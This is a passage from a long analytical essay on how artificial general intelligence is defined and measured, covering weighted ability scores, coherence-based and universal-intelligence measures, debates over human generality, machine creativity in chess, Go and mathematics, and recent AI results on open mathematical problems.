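*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, credits this definition with taking its list of abilities from earlier psychological theory. A developer therefore can't pass by picking the abilities its model happens to have. But the audit distinguishes the origin of the theory from the later choice of adapted tests and weights. A century of research on people supports the list much better than it supports giving each ability 10 points.

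Nobody appears to have published AGI scores for the models of 2026. In August, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores from the 2025 table. It also reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions and assigns vision and hearing to neither, so both have a weight of zero. The 57% figure describes a model more than a year old and should not be used to represent the best current systems. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI at intellectual work on a computer. It finds the model's profile still jagged, although simple errors no longer explain the gaps.

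### Counting a weakness more heavily

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging altogether. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. Engineers see the same thing in machines, where the worst component often sets the limit for the whole. Fourati concludes that a measure of general intelligence should penalise imbalance, and uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

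M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit only the lowest score counts. The three test-takers from the opening example come out as follows:

| | P | Q | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 61.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 42.4 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
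| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 24.4 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 | 50 |

P's total falls sharply, as Fourati intends, because its memory is so poor. But Q also overtakes the person, because Q's abilities are the most even of the three. The choice of p therefore matters as much as the choice of weights.

Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single value of p. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is from the slightly earlier version of the table that Fourati used.

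These figures are low largely because of the zero for storing memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with a hundredth would have given about 39%. Nobody can measure the difference between a millionth and a hundredth of a person's ability to store memories, so a score that depends on it this much can't be precise. Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 30% without changing the others. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, and the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

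The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning is an average that includes a zero for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati took the geometric mean of the five parts of reasoning, the 70% fell to 19% with the published weights and to 5% with equal weights. The same method would give an educated adult who has forgotten all her calculus but earns full marks for everything else about 6% for mathematics and 76% overall, while ordinary averages would give her 80% and 98%.

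Fourati supports the 24% by comparing it with GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the share of hard puzzles a model solves to equal its share of a human's general ability.

A strength can sometimes make up for a weakness, though Fourati is right that it can't always. A good filing system may let a forgetful lawyer do excellent work, but it won't help a forgetful waiter much. How much a score should let strengths offset weaknesses depends on what someone wants the test-taker to do.

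### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to derive the weights from a principle. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and proposed measuring it by adding up the agent's success in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every μ in E.

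- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Noughts and crosses is one example, and a simulated stock market is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
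- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. An agent that earned rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 would score 0.119, while one that earned 0.5, 0.9 and 1 would score 0.092. The first agent ranks higher even though it does worse in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment has most of the weight.

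This measure avoids two of the difficulties with the AGI score. Nobody has to decide which abilities belong on the list, and the formula doesn't refer to people. But the measure has two other serious difficulties.

No computer can calculate this measure exactly. To show that a program is the shortest one for an environment, someone would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Researchers can estimate the measure by sampling programs and stopping the slow ones, but they have to choose the sampling method and the time limit.

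The weights also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure length. A chess environment takes only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, but might take thousands in another. A classic theorem limits the disagreement between any two languages to a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. A fixed difference hardly matters for very long programs, but a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Since the choice of language is arbitrary, so are the weights, and someone could design a language that gives the shortest programs to the environments where a favoured agent does best.

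Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition for a different reason. They argue that the goal is not feasible because no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. This is a good objection to universal intelligence as a target for engineers, but a weaker one to its use as a measure, because a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

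Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point after another. All such methods perform equally well on average across every possible function on a finite set of points, provided that each function counts equally and no method tests the same point twice.

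A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a forecaster learns whether Monday and Tuesday were wet or dry and has to predict Wednesday. Of the eight possible three-day sequences, a forecaster who always predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday is right in four, and so is one who always predicts the opposite. If all eight sequences were equally likely, no forecaster could do better than a coin toss. But in most places a wet day makes another wet day more likely, so the first forecaster does better.

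The theorem shows that no method is best on every possible problem, and that a learner succeeds only if its assumptions fit the problems it is given. Some learners can still be better than others in practice, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and nearly all of these have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. One system could beat another on every problem that has a pattern and lose only on meaningless noise. The theorem also does not undermine Legg and Hutter's measure, whose weights are deliberately unequal.

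Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This argument is strongest when the tasks have nothing in common, but some tasks overlap. Someone who learns arithmetic, for example, has already done part of the work of learning bookkeeping and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity.

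### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every such scheme is bound to be arbitrary. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive work into types of task, weighting each type, scoring a system on each, and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious weaknesses. The system might score 3.56 for intelligence on "Model X". But there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number, and no fact about the world makes one of them correct.

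Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their argument on a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call intelligence more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Both ranges are enormous, and there is no correct way to divide them into types or to weigh the types against each other. People do badly in most possible environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A list of tasks that people do well therefore reflects a human point of view, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, shouldn't be the standard.

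Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles typical human intelligence and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest that people have met so far. A strange intelligence can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that almost no person would make, even within one subject. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody notices, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program has no real understanding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little from a machine's high IQ score about what else it can do.

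The idea builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), which contrasts AGI with "savant systems" that exceed people in some abilities and fall far short in others. Schneider counts current chatbots among them, and observes that developers would have to "dumb down" such a system's strengths to make it behave like an ordinary person. If so, a machine may never pass through a broadly humanlike stage, and anyone who expects that stage as a warning of superintelligence could miss the real signs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, but point out that many autistic people object to the word "savant", which has been used to stereotype them.

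Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights is weaker for comparisons among AI models, whose abilities tend to rise and fall together, than for comparisons between models and people. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If ten benchmarks all correlated at that level, one researcher could total any five, another could total the other five, and the two sets of totals would still correlate at 0.93. The researchers would rank the models in nearly the same order despite sharing no tests. They allow for this by saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. But that agreement can break down when models are compared with people, because a model that is far ahead in knowledge may be far behind in memory. Weights that barely affect a ranking of models can then decide whether a model is above the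 human level.

### Comparing without agreed weights

Some comparisons don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. If one test-taker does at least as well as another on every ability, and better on at least one, its combined score is higher under any positive weights. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in the AGI score and level on the other three. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable therefore doesn't depend on the weights, but the size of its lead, 30 points, does.

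Comparisons of this kind produce a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. P, Q and the person in the opening example are unranked, since each beats each of the others at something. A partial order still depends on which abilities are on the list, and a longer list allows fewer rankings because one exception is enough to prevent one. It settles whether a system has human-level intelligence only if the system matches people on every ability or exceeds them on none.

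A stated purpose can settle more, often without exact weights. Suppose a clinic needs a receptionist who will remember its patients and changing procedures, and the managers agree only that memory should count for at least half of the score. The person then ranks first, Q second and P last, however the managers divide the remaining weight between knowledge and reasoning.

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. There is no natural way to add the price of bread to the price of a haircut, so they weight each price by its share of household spending. The result depends on the household, so a pensioner's inflation rate may differ from a student's, but it isn't arbitrary. Researchers could likewise weight each ability by the time people in an occupation spend using it.

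The evidence a score needs also depends on its purpose. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes four uses of a combined score: describing results, measuring a capability, predicting something else, and guiding a decision. As a description, GPT-5's 57% needs little more than accurate marking and arithmetic. As a measure of a capability, it needs evidence that the tests cover that capability and work the same way in machines as in people. If a company wants to use the score to predict how well a model will handle its accounts, it needs evidence from accounts the model has not seen.

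Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept nearly all of this, since they say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject a number that holds regardless of purpose, and the replies do not provide one. The managers can say that a system is at the human level as a receptionist for their clinic, but to say that it has human-level intelligence without specifying a purpose, they would still have to choose among weightings that give different results.

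### Are people general?

One way to defend the human level as a special point on the scale is to show that people have unusually general intelligence. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had said there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general".

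Goldfeder and colleagues set out LeCun's side in full. They respond to two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as walking, planning and abstract thinking. They reply that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and that the range looks wide only by human standards. Programmers found chess much easier to automate than walking, even though walking feels easier to people. The second reason is that a person can learn almost any specialty, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They reply that people learn well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

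Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he claims that a brain, like the large AI models companies now build, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. According to the investment site Webull, he also argues that humans evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People's intelligence feels general to them, they argue, because they can't see their own blind spots.

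Each side has an argument that fails to distinguish people from much simpler systems. One is that people can solve only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of everything else, so by that standard a person is no more general than a pocket calculator, and the word "general" stops being useful. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar objection from LeCun's critics, who say that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with a calculator. The other side's argument relies on what people could learn with unlimited time, memory and data. Under those conditions, a very crude program could also learn any computable task by trying every possible answer, so if people are general only in that sense, the program is too.

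Hassabis's better evidence for human generality is what people have achieved, especially in science. Chess alone is poor evidence because people invented it and would hardly have kept playing a game that nobody could follow, whereas nobody designed the behaviour of atoms to suit the human mind. LeCun's side can rightly say that we would not notice the sciences we are unable to invent, but people still went from gathering berries to developing quantum mechanics. People are very general compared with other animals and twentieth-century machines, but very narrow compared with the range of all possible problems. Neither comparison makes the human level a natural stage that every intelligent system must pass through.

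Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, which is close to a measure the AI researcher François Chollet had already proposed. They expect progress to come through specialized systems, and argue that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure by concentrating on that one task.

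AlphaFold shows that specialising can be worthwhile, but not that it always is. One Useful Thing describes how Claude Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard, although there were no public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. The same model screened 22 business ideas, then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter. These demonstrations did not compare the model with specialised systems, but they show one general-purpose model doing useful work in very different fields.

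Measuring adaptability also requires weighting different skills. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day and a new board game in a month, while another learns the game in a day and the language in a month. To say which is more adaptable, we have to decide how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues would count only tasks that have utility. They don't settle on a definition of utility, but they suggest economic value or agreement within a society. If utility means economic value, the language would probably count for more than the game. If it means agreement within a society, the answer could vary from one country to the next.

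## Is imaginative problem solving different in kind from raw information processing?

Some people would reject a machine's score under any weighting because they object to how the machine produced its answers. They say a person solves a hard problem by imagination, while a computer merely processes a great deal of information. If these differ in kind, a machine could equal people on every test and still lack the ability the tests are supposed to detect. The objection is much weaker if they differ only in degree.

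### From the Analytical Engine to three kinds of creativity

The distinction is older than the electronic computer. In 1842 the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, Menabrea and Lovelace divide mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws and so suits a machine, and a part that needs reasoning.

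Ada Lovelace translated the account into English and added her own notes. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". According to the longer passage in MacTutor's *Quotations Ada Lovelace*, the engine can do whatever people know how to order it to do, but it can't anticipate any truths, and its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

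In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replied to Lovelace's objection that a machine can never do anything new by arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him. He thought people missed this because they assumed that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Chess is a counterexample, because its rules determine whether White can always force a win, yet nobody who knows the rules knows the answer.

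Surprise is a weak test of originality, since a pair of dice can surprise people too. Turing's discussion of learning machines is a better reply to Lovelace. He expected that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. The engine Lovelace described could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The developers of a modern AI model specify how it should learn, but they could not write out the instructions for most of what it ends up doing.

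The philosopher Margaret Boden took up the question in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She also described three kinds of creativity:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
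- Exploring finds new possibilities within an established style of thought, which Boden called a conceptual space. A jazz pianist who improvises on a standard tune does this.
- Transforming changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had pictured carbon molecules as open chains until August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring.

Programmers can give a program rules for changing its other rules, and some did so long before Boden wrote. This weakens Lovelace's objection even against transforming, where it seems strongest because a program has to follow its rules. The harder problem is telling which changes are worth keeping.

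Combining and exploring look much more like information processing, so Boden's scheme doesn't separate all of imagination from it. People who want to separate the two have used four criteria: how someone found the answer, what the answer is like, how much work it took to find, and how widely the ability applies. Chess and Go are good for testing all four because the rules are fixed and researchers can count what a program does.

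### Process

Perhaps the most natural view is that people solve problems through insight, while machines search through possibilities. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that examined roughly 200 million chess positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Even at that speed, an exhaustive search is impractical. If there are 30 possible moves at every turn and a machine looks ten turns ahead, it has to examine 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion, which would take 34 days at 200 million a second. Deep Blue used a shortcut. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. In the ideal case, this reduces 590 trillion sequences to about 49 million, which would take a quarter of a second. But the program would have to try the best move first every time, so even this kind of search works better with good guesses.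 Grandmasters also helped IBM's engineers decide how Deep Blue should score the positions it reached, so it relied less on raw processing than its reputation suggests.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, relies far more on judgement. It starts with only the rules and plays against itself, which trains a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Its search concentrates on the promising moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

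The earlier arithmetic shows why such a small search can be enough. If good judgement leaves only three moves worth trying at each turn, looking ten turns ahead involves 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences, which AlphaZero could get through in about a second.

Judgement and search can also substitute for each other. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a Go rating of 5,185 when it used search. When it played the move its network rated highest, without searching, its rating fell to 3,055, close to that of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a simpler game. A program given ten times as much computation in training could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much during the game.

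For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves, to score the moves in 10 million games. They then trained a network to predict those scores. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without looking ahead. If insight means seeing a good move without working through the alternatives, this network has insight, all of which it learned from the results of Stockfish's search.

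In 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) attributes the discovery to a similar mixture of learned intuition and extensive computer search. Deep Blue's methods do differ from a grandmaster's, but so many systems lie between them that any sharp boundary would be arbitrary.

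### Product

We can also judge problem solving by whether the result is new and valuable, regardless of the process. The best-known example from a board game is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in such a position, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. A network in AlphaGo trained to predict human moves estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose this one. AlphaGo won the game.

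Move 37 was new, surprising and valuable, so it meets Boden's definition. It was also a product of search. A program that only imitated people would not have chosen the move, but AlphaGo chose it by looking ahead and estimating who was winning. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who sees the same strength in recent AI mathematics. He says machines succeed partly by exploring paths "that humans would judge to have a low probability of success". Machines can try these unlikely ideas because each attempt takes so little time and effort.

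In Boden's terms, the move was exploratory, since it left the rules of Go unchanged. Hassabis has suggested a harder test, inventing a game as good as Go. But most admired human moves are exploratory too. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and that move is widely considered creative. Judged by the results alone, the two moves look like the same kind of achievement.

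Go makes such judgements easy because every game has a winner. But mathematicians can check that a theorem is new and correct and still find it worthless. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* warns that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to knowledge. Gowers wants proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, and only people who understand a proof can judge whether it meets that standard.

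A good product can also come from a bad method. If a machine printed random notes for long enough, it would eventually print a fine tune, but most of the credit would belong to whoever picked it out. To rule out cases like this, we need to know how many attempts the product took.

### Cost

François Chollet made efficiency the centre of a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account three things: the system's priors (what it knows or can do at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Without some of the detail, his formula is the average, over all the tasks, of

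(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

Suppose two pupils reach the same standard in Spanish, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 1,000. If neither knew anything useful at the start, the first pupil scores ten times as high. But suppose the first already spoke Italian, and we count that as 400 hours of lessons. The totals are then 500 and 1,000, and the first pupil scores only twice as high. The 400 is a guess, and prior knowledge is hard to measure in real cases too.

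By this standard, chess programs look much less intelligent than their results suggest. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself while learning chess, about 240 times the 180,000 or so that a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. Deep Blue had little experience of its own, but its engineers gave it enormous priors by building in human chess knowledge.

Humans also start with a lot built in, because evolution has prepared babies' brains for objects, space and other people. Chollet treats these built-in abilities as priors and says a fair comparison requires test-takers with similar ones. Someone could object that evolution was a very long and wasteful training run, and that including it would make people look far less efficient. Chollet's measure can therefore give quite different results depending on whether evolution is counted as training.

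The definition also leaves out computation, although Chollet mentions it as a possible addition. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Claude produced over 600 initial ideas and about 31 million tokens of mathematics, or roughly 23 million words. A person writing 2,000 words a day would need more than thirty years to produce that much. Machine answers can still be cheap. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that AI systems attempted a set of research-level problems for tens to hundreds of dollars each.

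Researchers can therefore measure the resources a learner uses, provided they say whether they are counting games, words, energy or dollars. But these measurements don't establish a difference in kind, because no particular number of practice games separates an intelligent learner from an unintelligent one.

### Range

Deep Blue could not have played noughts and crosses unless someone had reprogrammed it. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network was useless at Go. The ability to handle different games came more from the method and its designers than from any of the networks.

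Even within one game, a program with superhuman judgement in ordinary positions can fail in unfamiliar ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by tricking KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones. It otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. People then learned the trick and used it themselves.

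According to Gamburd, the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test in which an AI prover gets no outside data or theory and is asked whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. Srinivasa Ramanujan could state the conjecture in elementary terms, but later mathematicians needed elaborate theories to prove it. Sarnak expects the machine to fail because most such proofs depend on developing new concepts, a step Boden would call transforming.

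It would be extraordinary for an AI to pass this test, but failing it would show little about how machines differ from people. Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries, and every living mathematician depends on those theories too.

Range is still the most useful of the four lines for anyone deciding how far to trust a system. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model that can solve a very hard problem in number theory might still struggle to plan a wedding. But range also comes in degrees, and people's range is limited too. Chess lessons, for instance, seem to do little for children's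 other schoolwork.

### Artificial general cleverness

In December 2025 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, made probably the strongest current case for a difference in kind. He doubted that current tools could reach genuine AGI, but thought a weaker "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real, meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised means. These may be random, rely on brute force, or copy tricks from the training data, and they may be wrong. They can still succeed at a growing range of tasks when strict checking filters out the failures.

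Tao accepts that cleverness is useful and impressive. He compares the disappointment it leaves to that of learning how a magic trick works. He argues that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, so we usually infer one from the other, but that they no longer go together in AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Terence Tao in March 2026 for an example of intelligence that isn't just cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One has an idea, they test it, it fails, and they modify it. They gradually learn what works and what doesn't until they see a way forward. Tao compared AI tools to robots that repeatedly jump at a high wall and fall back. They can't grab a handhold partway up, stay there, and jump again from it.

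Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, extend the argument to what AI produces. When people wrote all the proofs, a proof was good evidence that somebody understood why the theorem was true. AI can produce a proof without anyone having that understanding. Experienced mathematicians rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of a proof, which includes whether it shows which steps are most important. A system trained only to satisfy a proof checker might produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but from which readers learn very little.

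Klowden and Tao also acknowledge that people treated chess as a good measure of intelligence until computers won by exploring game trees "mindlessly", and then largely stopped using it that way. Critics call this moving the goalposts. The change can also be a reasonable correction, because people had valued chess skill as a sign of other abilities, and Deep Blue showed that a player could have the skill without them.

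Tao's distinction explains why AI systems can be both so impressive and so unreliable. Its weak point is the claim about partial progress, which describes particular tools at a particular time. By November, Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* was quoting a different account from Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude on the proof. Alpöge wrote that he set up a combination of two ideas and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. That sounds more like climbing from a handhold than repeated jumping, although it is one participant's impression. The models' lack of long-term memory, which Tao also mentioned to Patel, is a clearer difference, but an engineer could add such memory without changing how a model reasons.

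### Insight as guided search

The opposing view is that people search too, and that insight is what a well-guided search feels like. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described human problem solving this way from the 1950s. Simon later studied chess masters with William Chase. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could rebuild far more of it from memory than a beginner could. The master's advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise patterns they have seen many times. An apparent flash of insight may therefore depend on a large store of experience, much as AlphaZero's judgement does.

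Gowers describes mathematical talent in similar terms. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he thinks people still have a better "nose" for whether an approach is working and when to abandon it. This lets a mathematician prune a search tree that no computer could exhaust. On this account, mathematicians and machines both search, but mathematicians prune better, which is the same kind of advantage AlphaZero had over Stockfish.

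The history of science also has plenty of trial and error. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Patel and Tao discussed Johannes Kepler, who first thought that the five regular solids, such as the cube, determined the spacing of the planets. Tycho Brahe's observations showed that the theory was off by about 10%. Kepler spent years trying other ideas before finding that the orbits are ellipses. Patel suggested that Kepler was like a language model set to give more random answers. Tao agreed that trying all kinds of ideas was part of the process, but said it needed an equal amount of checking, which Brahe's unusually precise data made possible.

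Kepler's work supports both sides. He tried many ideas that failed, but he also used the data to work out the planets' actual orbits, so he knew what a better theory had to explain. If a machine made a thousand unconnected guesses and a checker accepted the last one, it would have reached the same answer without learning anything from the first 999. Even if everyone solves problems by searching, searches that build on their failures are really different from searches that don't, but nothing restricts the better kind to people.

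Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that measuring creativity directly can settle the question. They note that people commonly call an output creative if it is novel and high-quality, but that quality is subjective and varies by field, especially when the output has entirely new features. They add that novelty and quality may simply be general features of intelligent behaviour. They therefore leave creativity out of their ten faculties and propose testing abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking and producing a wide variety of ideas.

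These substitutes might not measure what Lovelace and Tao care about. A language model can list two hundred uses for a brick in a minute, but that is little evidence of whether it could have thought of the benzene ring. Psychologists have the same problem with people, because someone who does well on the brick test may never have an important idea. Without a better test, nobody can say what the human level of creativity is or whether a machine has reached it.

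## How well do machines do on problems that need a new idea?

Open problems in mathematics test originality more directly than listing uses for a brick. Experts have tried and failed to solve them, so an AI system that succeeds can't have copied the solution from its training data, although it may have copied all the ingredients. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems on 6 October 2026. AI systems have since settled some even more famous problems. People guided the systems to very different degrees, and nobody can yet say exactly where the new idea is in several of the proofs.

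### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator moves the points of a space without bending straight lines or shifting the origin. Stretching and rotating are examples. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For instance, when an operator doubles the width of a flat sheet, every point on the horizontal line through the origin stays on that line.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the origin alone. A Hilbert space is a kind of space with lengths and angles. An operator is bounded if there is a limit to how much it can stretch anything, and a subspace is closed if it includes its own limit points.

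With complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions above one, every operator has an invariant subspace. Familiar operators in infinitely many dimensions have them too. The standard infinite-dimensional example is ℓ², the space of endless lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. One operator on ℓ² puts a zero at the front of each list and moves everything else along one place. Lists that start with zero still start with zero afterward, so they form an invariant subspace.

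Anthropic's Claude built an operator on ℓ² that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, which is a very demanding property. If the operator is applied repeatedly to any list in ℓ² except the all-zero one, sums of multiples of the results must come arbitrarily close to every list in the space. Otherwise, the lists these sums can approach would form such a subspace.

According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), Claude started from spaces with finitely many dimensions and from nilpotent operators, which reduce everything to zero when applied enough times. For example, the operator that turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b) leaves only zeros after three applications. Claude joined larger and larger spaces in an increasingly complicated arrangement, made small adjustments, and took the limit. The operators at the finite stages all have invariant subspaces, but the limit has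 none.

People seem to have contributed little to the mathematics. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that Anthropic credits an internal research model, while the company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in some Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, so Go Check Yourself checked and confirmed that Claude's operator acts on a true Hilbert space. The paper appeared only on 2 December, so it is too early to know how much of the construction comes from the older ones.

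### The permanent and the determinant

The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, is ad − bc. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. Both formulas get much longer for larger tables, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a 13 × 13 table, for which each has more than six billion terms. A shortcut taught at university finds that table's determinant in about 1,400 arithmetic steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. Complexity theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

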